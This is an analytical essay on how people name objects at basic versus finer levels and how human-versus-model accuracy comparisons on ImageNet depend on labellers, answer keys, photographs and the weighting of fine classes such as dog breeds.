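Even people with no special knowledge use a narrower level for some things. Murphy discusses the hypothesis that basic categories are both informative and distinctive. An informative category lets people infer a lot about its members, and a distinctive one differs from the categories it contrasts with. "Robin" and "penguin" are both informative, but "penguin" is more distinctive because robins look much like other small birds, while penguins look like hardly anything else.

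This suggests that people should recognise a penguin as a penguin before they recognise it as a bird. Murphy and Brownell tested the prediction in 1985 and found that people did confirm "penguin" faster than "bird". Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn had obtained similar results for atypical objects in 1984, and had introduced the term "entry point" for the level at which an object someone sees first matches something in memory. For most things the entry point is the basic level, but people recognise a racing car as a racing car before they recognise it as a car.

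The same study helps explain why typical members are harder. When Jolicoeur and colleagues showed pictures of common birds, dogs, cars and boats for 75 milliseconds instead of a full second, people became slower and less accurate with narrow names such as "collie". They needed the extra time to take in the details.

A class's depth in a taxonomy is therefore a poor guide to whether it is too fine. "Flamingo" and "ostrich" are on ImageNet's list at about the same depth as various small songbirds, but most people would call these two animals "flamingo" and "ostrich" rather than "bird", even without being asked for the species. Counting ImageNet's overly fine classes requires looking at the animals as well as the hierarchy.

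Faces are the most familiar exception. Tanaka (2001) found in *The entry point of face recognition* that adults treat familiar faces much as birdwatchers treat birds, identifying the person as quickly as they identify the face as human. Tanaka and Philibert regard this as a kind of expertise that nearly everyone has. Other researchers think the brain handles faces in a special way. If they are right, we can learn little from faces about how practice could change the way people identify dogs or cars.

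People also do this with particular objects they know well. Tanaka and Philibert cite experiments in which people recognised landmarks such as the Leaning Tower of Pisa faster by name than as towers. But this knowledge can be very narrow. Someone who can pick out their own golden retriever in a park may be bad at recognising other golden retrievers, and Tanaka and Taylor imagine a collie owner who calls collies "collies" but every other breed "dogs". A person's preferred level can therefore vary within a single branch of a taxonomy, and averaging over many people hides this variation.

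### Oaks in Michigan and Guatemala

The students who said "tree" in 1976 lived in and around a Californian city. Janet Dougherty later asked children from an American city and children of the Tzeltal Maya, a farming people in Mexico, to name pictures of common plants. According to Tanaka and Philibert, the American children said "tree" where the Tzeltal children used names as specific as "oak". Brian Stross had already found that Tzeltal children learn the narrower plant names before the wider ones.

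This fits Brent Berlin's view that the level of oaks, trout and robins, which anthropologists call the folk-generic rank, is fundamental in every traditional society. Berlin wrote that such groups stand out "as beacons on the landscape of biological reality". It is therefore odd that Californian students did not treat them as basic. Medin and Waxman, in *Conceptual organization*, suggest three possible reasons. The students may have known less about nature, they may have had fewer species around them to tell apart, or anthropologists and psychologists may have measured different things, since Berlin relied heavily on names and Rosch more on perceptual tasks.

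In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) chose inference as a measure they could use in both kinds of society. They asked students at Northwestern University questions such as: if all trout have enzyme X, how likely is it that all fish have it? They put similar questions, about unfamiliar diseases, to the Itzaj Maya, who live in the Guatemalan rainforest and know its plants and animals very well. In both groups, confidence dropped between the level of "trout" and the level of "fish". If "fish" and "tree" were the most important categories for the students, their confidence should have stayed high up to that level and dropped only above it.

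Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997), in *Generic Species and Basic Levels*, found the same pattern among 12 Itzaj and 21 young people raised in Michigan. They used five levels, from "plant" and "animal" down to varieties such as the spotted sugar maple, and asked whether a property of one category would extend to all, some or none of a wider one. The answers depended most on whether the conclusion went beyond the level of oaks and robins, which accounted for 37.2% of the variation in the Itzaj answers and 19.5% in the Michigan answers. Cultural differences were smaller. Going beyond "tree" or "bird" had more effect on the Michigan group's answers (6.6% of the variation, against 2.2% for the Itzaj), and only the Itzaj made a slight distinction below "oak".

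Coley and colleagues explain the students' answers by separating knowledge from expectation. A student who can't tell an oak from a maple may still expect all oaks to have something important in common. Language could create this expectation, since names like "red oak" and "white oak" show that both are oaks. Atran and colleagues put more weight on a belief they think people everywhere hold, that each kind of living thing has a hidden essence that makes it what it is.

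These experiments can't easily distinguish between the two explanations. Many questions moved from a name like "rainbow trout" to "trout", so the words themselves encouraged the inference, and the Itzaj names often work the same way. Another weakness is that the students did not do a naming task, so the mismatch between the two levels comes from a comparison with other students who had named pictures twenty years earlier.

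Still, the results make everyday names a less reliable guide to which distinctions matter. A person may say "tree" because that is all they can recognise, yet believe that the difference between an oak and a maple is important. That person would value a program that can tell the two apart. To find out which labels people want from a program, researchers have to ask them.

### How hard everyday fine distinctions are

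Biederman, Subramaniam and colleagues (1999) argue in *Subordinate-level object classification reexamined* that researchers had been wrong to treat the many distinctions people make below the basic level as one process. A round table differs from a square one in the shape of a large part, and the difference is easy to put into words. Makes of car often differ in a small detail such as the logo, which people can find once they have recognised the thing as a car and know where to look. Where there is no such feature, people have to judge fine differences in measurement, such as how strongly an edge curves.

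Biederman and colleagues claim that large parts and small local details account for the overwhelming majority of the shape distinctions people make in everyday life, at the basic level and below. People usually make these distinctions quickly and accurately, and a beginner can often learn them from a verbal description. Few everyday cases require fine judgements of measurement.

If this is right, the claim that people lose accuracy below the basic level can't hold for every fine category. People should do well on a long list of tables with different shapes, or on makes of car if the badges are visible. Some differences between animals seem easy to describe too. When people listed characteristics for Tanaka and Taylor, 78% of the body parts they listed for breeds and species came with a description, as in "floppy ears", compared with 14% for "dog" and "bird".

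But the claim is about distinctions that people already make, and people tend to avoid difficult ones. Benchmark makers don't have to, and ImageNet's organisers added dog breeds because many of them look alike. Floppy ears, for example, distinguish a beagle from a German shepherd but not from a basset hound. The claim also covers only shape, while coat and markings matter a great deal for dogs and birds. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that people are bad at fine distinctions in general, but very little reason to expect them to do well on 118 breeds.

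### What remains of the first premise

The argument began from the claim that people name and sort things mostly at one middle level. That claim holds only if it specifies a population and a purpose. A given group of people doing a given task will usually prefer one level for each kind of object. Most city-dwellers describing a photograph will say "dog", "bird" and "chair", but also "penguin" and the names of people they know. This narrower claim is enough for the argument if the score is meant to show how well a program does what such people do when they look at a picture, but not if it is meant to help a birdwatcher choose an identification app.

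The restated premise also makes it harder to defend ImageNet's choice of 118 dog breeds by appealing to experts. The dog experts mostly said "dog" when shown some of the best-known breeds in America. A list of 118 bird species would at least match how birdwatchers name what they see.

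## How people and models scored on ImageNet

Most of the evidence for the argument's second premise, that people lose more accuracy than models do on categories below the basic level, comes from a few comparisons on ImageNet. These comparisons included seven people in all, and at least six of them were authors of the papers that reported the results.

### Karpathy against GoogLeNet

GoogLeNet won the 2014 contest with a top-5 error of 6.7%. Andrej Karpathy, a Stanford doctoral student who shared an office with the organisers, built a web page to test how well a person would do. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) describes the page, which showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 classes, with similar classes close together and 13 example pictures for each class. The labeller picked five classes.

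Karpathy had difficulty finding labellers. He considered using Mechanical Turk, then paying undergraduates, before he held a "labeling party" for colleagues who knew the dataset well. Even after he used GoogLeNet's guesses to narrow the list of classes to about 100, people kept missing the correct class, and their error rates reached 13% to 15%. He ended up doing most of the labelling himself. He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute, though some dogs, birds and monkeys took him several minutes each.

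The first labeller's top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues calculate that if the two were equally accurate, the person would lead by this much only 2.2% of the time. A second labeller practised on 100 pictures, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Nearly half of the second labeller's mistakes came from not noticing the right class on the list.

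Karpathy got 76 pictures wrong and GoogLeNet got 102 wrong. He and the organisers then went through the mistakes by hand and sorted them by cause. These were the main ones:

| Cause of the mistake | Karpathy (76) | GoogLeNet (102) |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar kinds, such as dog breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Not knowing that the class was on the list | 18 | – |
| Too few example pictures of the class | 4 | – |
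| Several listed objects in one picture | 12 | 24 |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Filter that changed colours or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other likeness | 0 | 6 |

The first row supports the second premise. Confusions between similar kinds made up 37% of Karpathy's mistakes and 7% of GoogLeNet's. If such confusions had counted as correct, Karpathy's error would have been 3.2% and GoogLeNet's 6.3%. But the human figures come from Karpathy alone, and he helped classify the mistakes himself.

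The programs' results for individual classes fit the same pattern. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best score that any entry from 2012 to 2014 achieved on each class. These scores averaged 97.0% for natural things and 92.8% for man-made ones. The hardest classes, with accuracy as low as 59%, included "hook", "water bottle" and "restaurant", which people can recognize without expert knowledge.

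### The claim to have passed human level

Five months after Karpathy's post, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% from six neural networks combined. The paper's subtitle was "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification", and the human level was Karpathy's 5.1%.

A lead of 0.16 percentage points over one person, Karpathy, is too small to show whether the networks were slightly better or slightly worse than he was. His score comes from a sample of 1,500 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about 1.1 points in either direction, so his error on the full test set of 100,000 could easily have been anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%.

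Kaiming He and colleagues were the first to claim better-than-human performance on ImageNet, but their text was more cautious than their subtitle and included much of the case against the comparison. They pointed out that many of Karpathy's errors came from fine distinctions, and they showed pictures of a coucal, a komondor and a yellow lady's slipper that their system had named correctly. People can easily see that these are a bird, a dog and a flower, they wrote, but most could not name the species or breed. Their system did worst on letter openers (49% error), spotlights (38%) and restaurants (36%). They cautioned that the result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, because programs still made obvious mistakes with everyday categories.

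Karpathy responded to the new results by adding a note to his post. "Human accuracy is not a point", he wrote, because it depends on how much effort and expertise people bring. His impatient and barely trained labmates had error rates of up to 15%. His own was 5.1%, and he guessed that a team of dedicated experts might reach 3%, or 2% at best.

The date at which programs passed "human level" depends on which people they are compared with. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people without training had a median top-5 accuracy of 81% on Karpathy's web page. Programs passed that median in 2012, three years before they passed Karpathy.

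### Five labellers and 2,000 photographs

Shankar and colleagues spent a year on a more thorough comparison, scored by multi-label accuracy, which accepts any correct label. The five labellers, A to E, all co-wrote the paper. A, B and C first judged whether each of 182,597 different answers that 72 models had given to 40,683 pictures was correct. They then stayed away from the pictures for six months so that they would forget them. D and E, who had never seen the test pictures, joined for the training.

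All five practised on 3,000 other pictures. Some exercises covered a single group, such as terriers, monkeys or rays, and gave immediate feedback on each answer. The labellers wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar classes apart, with detailed entries for 431 classes. A dog-show judge with 20 years' experience explained the differences between breeds and helped to identify the hardest dogs. The judge did not take the test, so the study doesn't show how a dog expert would have scored.

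The test had 2,000 pictures, half from ImageNet's validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that Benjamin Recht and others collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The labellers could consult their guide and 100 example pictures per class. They took a median of 26 seconds per picture and 36 hours for the whole job, though one picture could take as long as 40 minutes.

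Afterwards they reviewed the key again, in case it lacked a correct answer that only a person had given. During this review, they could not look up their own answers, and they mixed in answers from models. They added labels to 531 of the pictures.

The table shows multi-label accuracy, in percent, for the labellers who scored lowest and highest on the original pictures, and for the best model, a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

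| Pictures | Labeller | All classes | Without dogs | Objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Human A | 91.9 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| ImageNet | Human E | 97.3 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | Human A | 91.1 | 93.4 | 96.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | Human E | 96.5 | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | Best model | 89.6 | 90.1 | 89.1 |

On the original pictures, three of the five people scored higher than the best model, and E's lead was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.037). Shankar and colleagues found that all five scored 3 to 9 points higher than the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. Those claims were about five years too early when the comparison is with people this well prepared.

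Leaving out the dogs raised the people's scores by an average of 1.9 points and the best model's by about half a point. Counting only objects raised the people's scores by an average of 3.3 points and lowered the model's by half a point. To check whether this was chance, Shankar and colleagues left out other classes at random 1,000 times, and the people's scores never changed as much.

The table also implies that accuracy on the dogs, which make up 11.8% of the classes, was roughly 75% for A, 87% for E and 92% for the model. Accuracy was lower on the dogs than on the other classes by almost 20 points for A, about 12 for E and about 4 for the model. This is the clearest support for the second premise in any of the ImageNet studies, although each estimate is based on only about 118 pictures.

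People and models also failed on different pictures. All five people missed the same ten, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27, of which 19 showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Every person and every model missed only two of the same pictures, both of which had dogs in them. The people seem to have known when they were likely to be wrong. On the roughly three-quarters of the original pictures that typically took them a minute or less, A scored 97.6% and E 99.5%, compared with 96.2% for the model.

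In this study, the choice of photographs affected the comparison between people and models more than the choice of categories did. ImageNetV2 has the same classes as ImageNet but new photographs. All the models scored 5 to 8 points lower on it, while no person's score changed by more than about one point. On the original photographs, E led the best model by 1.8 points. Leaving out the dogs increases this lead to 2.7 points, and leaving out all animals increases it to 3.8. Keeping every class but switching to the new photographs increases it to 6.9.

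### How far five authors can stand for people

The five labellers knew the dataset unusually well and helped decide which answers were right. If they shared a mistaken idea about a dog breed, the mistake could have appeared in both their answers and the answer key. That would have raised their scores, most of all on classes that are hard to tell apart. They still did worst on dogs, so this bias can't explain their difficulty and may have made it look smaller than it was.

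The more serious problem is that only five people were tested. Their scores on the original pictures ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%, a spread three times E's lead over the best model. Five volunteers are too few to estimate how well people in general would do after the same training, and Shankar and colleagues expected longer training to raise the scores. With five different people, the best person might have scored below the model. The pattern on dogs is more reliable than the ranking, because leaving out the dogs raised all five people's scores more than the model's.

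But dogs differ from most of the other classes both because they are animals and because their classes lie below the basic level. The premise is about level, which the test never varied for a given picture. Nobody could answer "dog", so the study does not measure how much accuracy a person loses between "dog" and "Eskimo dog".

The 590 object classes include many narrow ones besides the various chairs, such as ballpoints and fountain pens, or acoustic and electric guitars. Even A, the weakest of the five people, scored 97.0% on the objects. Shankar and colleagues did not report the narrow objects separately, but people can't have done badly on many of them. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that people who have trained for the test but are not experts lose more accuracy than models do on closely related animals, which is a smaller claim than the second premise.

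### The models move ahead

Two years later, the best models had passed Human E's score. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) set out to examine every mistake that a leading model still made. They used ViT-3B, which has three billion parameters, and the 20,000 validation pictures for which Shankar and colleagues had made a multi-label key. By that key, the model made 676 mistakes.

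A panel of five, again all authors, reviewed each one using the labelling guide and web searches. In one case, the model had labelled a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings as a "taxi". The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, checked what its taxis looked like and found that the model was right. The paper's title comes from another case, in which the key listed an unbaked bagel as "dough" and the model labelled it "bagel".

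The panel struck out 298 of the 676 supposed mistakes (44%) because the answer was correct, the picture was unclear or the answer key was wrong. It then reviewed 198 new answers from a second model, Greedy Soup, that had been counted as mistakes, and struck out 92 of them. A key that lists only the labels someone has already thought of will count a new correct answer as a mistake.

The remaining mistakes were real, and the panel judged about 40% of ViT-3B's to be "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. For example, the model called pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Minor mistakes included confusing two breeds of large white dog, the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees. Greedy Soup was more accurate, but 36% of its mistakes were still major.

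Vasudevan and colleagues then rescored Human E's answers to the 1,000 original pictures with the corrected key and compared them with the models' answers:

| Multi-label accuracy (%) | All classes | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Soup | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| ViT-3B | 97.8 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| Best human (E) | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |

Greedy Soup got about twelve more pictures right than E on organisms, and E got about one more right on objects. The models had thus caught up with E on objects and gone well past E on organisms. E scored 3.6 points lower on organisms than on objects, while Greedy Soup scored 0.4 points lower. This again fits the second premise, but it adds no new evidence about people, since E's answers date from the winter of 2019.

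The review may also have favoured the models a little. The panel looked only at pictures that one of the models had got wrong, so it had more chances to find that a model was right than that E was. Its corrections raised ViT-3B's score on the 20,000 pictures from 96.3% to 97.9%, and E's score on the 1,000 from 97.3% to 97.4%. However, Shankar and colleagues had already checked the people's answers in 2020, so there may have been little left to correct.

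By 2022 fine distinctions had become the main difficulty for models too. The panel attributed 64% of ViT-3B's remaining mistakes to confusion between similar classes. Another 14% involved an unlisted object that resembled a listed class, such as a chinchilla that the model called a hamster. In 2014, confusion between similar kinds had accounted for only 7% of GoogLeNet's errors. The 64% and 7% figures are not strictly comparable, because GoogLeNet had five guesses per picture and the later panel also counted confusion between similar objects, such as a wall clock and a sundial. But small objects, filters and drawings had caused many of GoogLeNet's errors, and as models improve on these, fine distinctions make up more of the errors that remain. The ImageNet results suggest only that people lose more accuracy than models do on fine distinctions among animals, not that models lose none.

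Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes. They classed 36 of these as fine-grained, so a confusion between similar classes can be obvious to a person. A newer model, a version of CoCa with a top-1 accuracy of 91.0%, got 42 of the 68 right, while most older ones got between 10 and 25. The researchers found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix their worst mistakes first. A model can therefore outscore the best human labeller and still make mistakes that person would be unlikely to make.

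### The answer key in 2026

The latest large studies of ImageNet compare models with one another and use people to correct the labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* describes how seven annotators, trained by a group in Prague, relabeled all 50,000 validation images. It reports that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed no object from any ImageNet class.

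If those corrections are right, someone who identified every picture perfectly would match the original label only about 88% of the time, apart from lucky guesses. Greedy Soup matched it 90.9% of the time. A model can do this by learning to reproduce the same kinds of wrong labels from its training pictures. A higher top-1 score than a person's on the original labels is therefore no longer evidence that a model recognizes pictures better.

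*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, an earlier study by the same group, shows this happening. It tested 13 models on 625 classes, using both the old labels and the corrected ones. The most accurate model was EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels. On about 6% of the pictures, it gave the old label even though the annotators had rejected it. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, did so on less than 4%.

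EVA-02 led GPT-4o by 13.7 points on the old labels and by 7.7 on the new ones. But on pictures where the annotators had replaced the old label with a single new one, GPT-4o got 38% right and EVA-02 got 27%. *Are we done with ImageNet?* had already found in 2020 that recent models' gains were much smaller on new labels than on the original ones.

The best models now make so few real mistakes that wrong labels account for a large share of the errors counted against them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines a benchmark that draws half of its pictures from ImageNet. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the errors fell on pictures whose labels reviewers had flagged as wrong. Some of the reviewers were the Prague annotators, and the others were automatic judges. A gap of one or two points between a person and a model could easily come from such pictures.

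Correcting the key has also made it less independent of the models. The Prague annotators saw a model's 20 best guesses next to each picture, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced some decisions. In a follow-up, the annotators reviewed pictures on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and they adopted or added its answer about half the time. This probably makes the key more accurate, but a person who took the test today would be graded against a key based partly on models' answers, and might lose points for disagreeing with them.

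This matters most for wild animals. None of the seven annotators was an expert in these classes, so they relied on iNaturalist, a website of expert-checked photographs. One picture was labeled "horned viper" but showed a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert. The annotators confirmed this only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. When a model outscores a person on snakes or weasels, part of its lead may come from matching unreliable labels. Dogs are better evidence for the second premise because their labels seem more accurate.

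## How the list of categories sets the size and sign of the gap

The argument's third premise is that an overall score averages over categories, so dividing a domain more finely gives that domain more weight. Suppose a person correctly labels a share hᵢ of the pictures in category i, a model correctly labels a share mᵢ, and the category makes up a share wᵢ of the test. The person's overall score minus the model's is

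G = Σᵢ wᵢ (hᵢ − mᵢ).

The weights add up to 1, and the person is ahead when G is positive. The accuracies depend on the person and the model, but the test's makers alone set the weights.

Every ImageNet class counts equally, so a domain with k of the K classes has a weight of k/K. Dogs therefore have a weight of 11.8%, but would have only 0.1% as a single class among 883. Tsipras and colleagues sorted the classes into eleven groups and counted 68 classes of vehicle, so dog breeds have about 1.7 times the weight of all the cars, ships, trains and aircraft together.

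### More weight and harder questions

Splitting "dog" into breeds has two effects that are easy to confuse. Dogs make up more of the test, and dog pictures become harder to label correctly, because someone who mistakes an Eskimo dog for a husky is now wrong but would have been right when the answer was just "dog".

It helps to write accuracy on a domain as a × s, where a is the chance of seeing that the picture shows a dog at all, and s is the chance of then naming the right breed. With h for the person and m for the model, dogs contribute

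w (aₕsₕ − aₘsₘ)

to the gap. Finer classes raise w and lower s. Either can happen without the other. If a benchmark had ten classes of umbrella, one for each colour, umbrellas would have ten times the weight, but hardly anyone would make more mistakes. If it split dogs into breeds but kept the number of dog pictures the same, the pictures would get harder and the weight wouldn't change.

To isolate the effect of weight, researchers could keep the labels and change how much each class counts. To isolate the effect of difficulty, they could keep the pictures and accept any answer from the merged category, so that "husky" is correct for an Eskimo dog.

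Human A, the lowest-scoring of the five people whom Shankar and colleagues tested, trailed the best model of 2020 by 3.6 points. A trailed by about 17 points on dogs and by 1.8 on everything else, so the gap breaks down as

0.118 × (−17.0) + 0.882 × (−1.8) = −2.0 − 1.6 = −3.6.

If all the dog pictures counted as one class among 883, with the breed labels kept, A would trail by 1.8 points. If the pictures stayed the same but any breed counted as correct for any dog, A would trail by about 1.6, assuming that both A and the model nearly always recognise a dog as a dog. The results are similar because each change removes nearly all of the dogs' contribution to the gap. The first change leaves A slightly further behind because it gives more weight to the other classes, where A also trails.

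More than half of the model's lead over A therefore comes from dogs, but A is behind even without them.

### Break-even shares

To put A ahead, the test would need fewer animals of all kinds. Let w now be the share of the test that shows organisms, with objects making up the rest. ImageNet has 410 classes of organisms and 590 of objects, so w is 0.41. A led the model by 2.0 points on objects and trailed by 3.6 overall, which means that A must have trailed by about 11.7 points on organisms. For any other mixture,

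G = 2.0 × (1 − w) − 11.7 × w = 2.0 − 13.7w.

The gap is zero when w is about 15%, the break-even share. A would beat the model on a test with a smaller share of organisms, but ImageNet has nearly three times the break-even share.

By 2022 the comparison was much less sensitive to the mixture. On the corrected labels of Vasudevan and colleagues, Human E, the best of the five, led Greedy Soup by 0.2 points on objects and trailed it by 3.0 on organisms. The gap is

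G = 0.2 × (1 − w) − 3.0 × w = 0.2 − 3.2w,

and the break-even share is about 6%. Even that figure is fragile. A lead of 0.2 points on objects amounts to about one picture in 590, so one more mistake by E would have brought the break-even share down to roughly zero.

The same calculation works for other pairs in the two studies. Gaps are in points, and a positive gap means that the person leads.

| Person and model | Gap on objects | Gap on organisms | Break-even share of organisms |
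|---|---|---|---|
| A and the best model of 2020 | +2.0 | −11.7 | 15% |
| The same pair on ImageNetV2's new photographs | +7.6 | −7.3 | 51% |
| E and the best model of 2020 | +3.8 | −1.1 | 78% |
| E and ViT-3B (2022) | +0.9 | −2.0 | 31% |
| E and Greedy Soup (2022) | +0.2 | −3.0 | 6% |

A person wins on ImageNet's own mixture when the break-even share is above 41%. E's answers are the same in the last three rows, so the fall from 78% to 6% comes almost entirely from better models, with a small part from the corrected key. Within two years, E would have gone from winning on most mixtures of animals and objects to losing on nearly all of them. The choice of photographs also matters. In the top two rows, the person, model and classes are the same, but new photographs raise the break-even share from 15% to 51%.

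Reweighting can reverse a ranking only if each side leads in at least one category. G is a weighted average of the gaps in each category, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If the person leads by p points in one group and trails by q in the other, the break-even share of the second group is p/(p + q). If the person trails in both, no share closes the gap. A trailed the model on dogs and on the rest of the test taken as a whole, so changing the share of dogs alone could not put A ahead.

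### What a coarser list would do

A natural remedy is to replace the 1,000 classes with the categories people ordinarily use. Wang and Cottrell (2015) made such a list for *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, to train a network on basic-level categories before finer ones, much as children learn. They asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each of the 1,000 classes, and each of the 860 broader categories above them, was subordinate, basic or superordinate. After settling some disagreements by hand, they were left with 308 categories.

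All 118 dog breeds became "dog", and the birds became "bird". Some of the resulting categories are odd, since few people would label a photograph "musteline mammal" or "supporting structure", and the list has both "footgear" and "footwear". But the list is published, and nobody designed it to favor people over machines.

About 60 of the 308 categories are animals, so animals would make up about 20% of the test if every category counted equally. That is half their present share and close to A's break-even point.

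Other coarse lists weight organisms and objects quite differently. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) groups classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse, such as the French horn and the cornet. It has 161 groups, 50 of which contain organisms, and leaves 74 classes ungrouped. Tsipras and colleagues used eleven groups, and five of them are animals, a larger share than animals have among the original classes. The table shows what A's gap would be if each group counted equally and the average gaps on organisms and objects stayed the same.

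| List | Categories | Share of organisms | A's gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 41% | −3.6 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 11 | 45% | −4.2 |
| Peychev and colleagues, grouped classes only | 161 | 31% | −2.2 |
| Wang and Cottrell | 308 | about 20% | −0.7 |

A coarser list can therefore make A look worse. The effect depends on how much the list merges animals compared with objects. The last figure probably overstates A's deficit, because dogs would also go from more than a quarter of the organism classes to one category in about 60. A trailed by about 9.5 points on organisms other than dogs, and using that figure gives a gap of about −0.3. Reweighting by basic-level categories would thus bring A almost level with the model, without accepting any answer that ImageNet counts as wrong.

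Merging the labels as well could put A ahead. If every mistake that A and the model made on organisms were a confusion within a merged category, only their mistakes on objects would remain. With the original pictures, A would then lead by 0.59 × 2.0, or about 1.2 points. This is a rough estimate, since some mistakes on organisms would remain after the merger and some mistakes on objects would disappear. The assumption about organisms is still plausible, because Peychev and colleagues found, across 962 models, that confusions within their groups explained up to 88% of a model's mistakes on organisms, compared with up to 50% for artifacts.

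The result of merging is harder to guess for Human E and Greedy Soup. On the larger set of 20,000 pictures, Peychev and colleagues' program classed 161 of Greedy Soup's 249 mistakes as confusions within one of their groups, leaving 88. If the same proportion holds for the 1,000 pictures that E also labelled, about 5 of the model's 14 mistakes would remain. E made about 26 mistakes, about 19 of them on organisms. E would draw level if about 21 of the 26 were confusions between similar classes. That is possible, but neither study gives the count.

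Researchers who merge labels also have to decide how to merge a program's answers. Wang and Cottrell trained a separate network on the 308 categories, and its top-5 accuracy was 81.31%, against 80.13% for the standard network on 1,000 classes. This small difference may understate the effect of merging. The new network had less to learn from, because Wang and Cottrell used at most 4,000 training pictures per category, even though they had nearly 148,000 of dogs. Allowing five guesses also excused many confusions between similar classes even without merging.

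*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) describes a cleaner way to compare people and programs on 16 everyday categories. The researchers kept the programs as trained and added up the probabilities each one gave to all the ImageNet classes within a category. Suppose a program is shown a dog and gives 20% to each of three terriers, 30% to a cat and 10% to a sofa. Its top answer is "cat", but its total for "dog" is 60%. Translating only the top answer into a category would count a mistake that adding up the probabilities avoids.

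### Five guesses

Top-5 scoring works like partly merging similar classes. Someone who can recognise a turtle but not its species can name every turtle on ImageNet's list in five guesses. Someone who can recognise a terrier but can't tell the 24 kinds apart will include the right one 21% of the time, and someone who can recognise a dog but knows nothing about the 118 breeds will do so about 4% of the time.

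Under top-5 scoring, someone who cannot tell apart the k classes in a group has a 5/k chance of including the right one, and is certain to include it if k is 5 or less. At least half of Peychev and colleagues' groups have four classes or fewer, so five guesses would cover them, but the largest has 31. Top-5 scoring therefore removes the penalty for not knowing the classes apart in most small groups, but leaves much of it in groups that the organisers divided very finely. Karpathy's confusions between similar kinds all happened with five guesses per picture.

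Someone who uses all five guesses on turtles also has none left for the other objects in the picture. None of this changes the weights in the formula.

### Partial credit for near misses

Another approach is to keep the fine classes but charge less for a near miss. In the comparison between Karpathy and GoogLeNet, Russakovsky and colleagues counted 28 such confusions among his mistakes and 7 among the program's, on 1,500 pictures. If a near miss earns a share c of full credit, Karpathy's lead in points is about

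1.7 + 1.4c.

The gap grows from 1.7 points with no credit for mistakes between similar classes to 2.4 with half credit and 3.1 with full credit. Credit helps whichever side makes more of its mistakes between such classes, and in 2014 that was clearly the person.

*Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) compared well-known networks from several years and found that the number of mistakes had dropped sharply, while the mix of near and distant mistakes had barely changed. If every network has much the same mix, counting near misses less heavily lowers all their error rates in proportion and doesn't change their ranking. This may explain why the contest's organisers saw no use for hierarchical error, which penalised distant confusions more. People's mistakes had a different mix, so this reasoning doesn't extend to comparisons with people.

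Hierarchical error still required an answer from the list of 1,000, which excludes "dog". Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, score answers at any level. They place the answer and the correct label in a taxonomy and list each one's ancestors, including itself. Hierarchical precision is the share of the answer's list that also appears on the label's list. Hierarchical recall is the share of the label's list that also appears on the answer's. Suppose the correct path is thing, animal, dog, Eskimo dog:

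| Answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Eskimo dog | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Dog | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Siberian husky | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Cat | 2/3 | 2/4 |

The person who says "dog" gets full precision because the answer is true, but loses a quarter of the recall because it is vague. The person who guesses the wrong breed scores lower overall. ImageNet's ordinary scoring gives the same score to the wrong breed, "dog" and "cat".

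This scoring can change rankings even among models. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues asked eight models that answer in free text to identify species in photographs. LLaVA came last when only exact matches counted, but it did well on precision because it gave broad answers that were usually true. GPT-4 had the most exact matches, but a model that made fewer specific but wrong claims ranked first on precision. The contest programs of 2012 could not differ in this way because they all had to give narrow labels. When people and models answer freely, they can differ in how specific their answers are as well as in what they recognise, and a single score mixes the two.

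*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tests 18 models on questions about living things and gives partial credit for close answers, such as "purple" for something blue. With partial credit, 11 models kept the same rank as under exact matching, and 7 changed rank.

Partial credit also brings back the problem of granularity, because the taxonomy determines which mistakes count as near. In the hierarchy that Wang and Cottrell worked from, "fish" is nine steps above its lowest class, "dog" five and "wolf" two. Under the organisers' measure, confusing two fish whose closest shared category is "fish" would count as nine steps and confusing two dog breeds as five at most, although nobody decided that confusing fish is nearly twice as bad. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues acknowledge that even taxonomies made by experts divide some branches more finely than others, and suggest that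 experts could give each step its own length.

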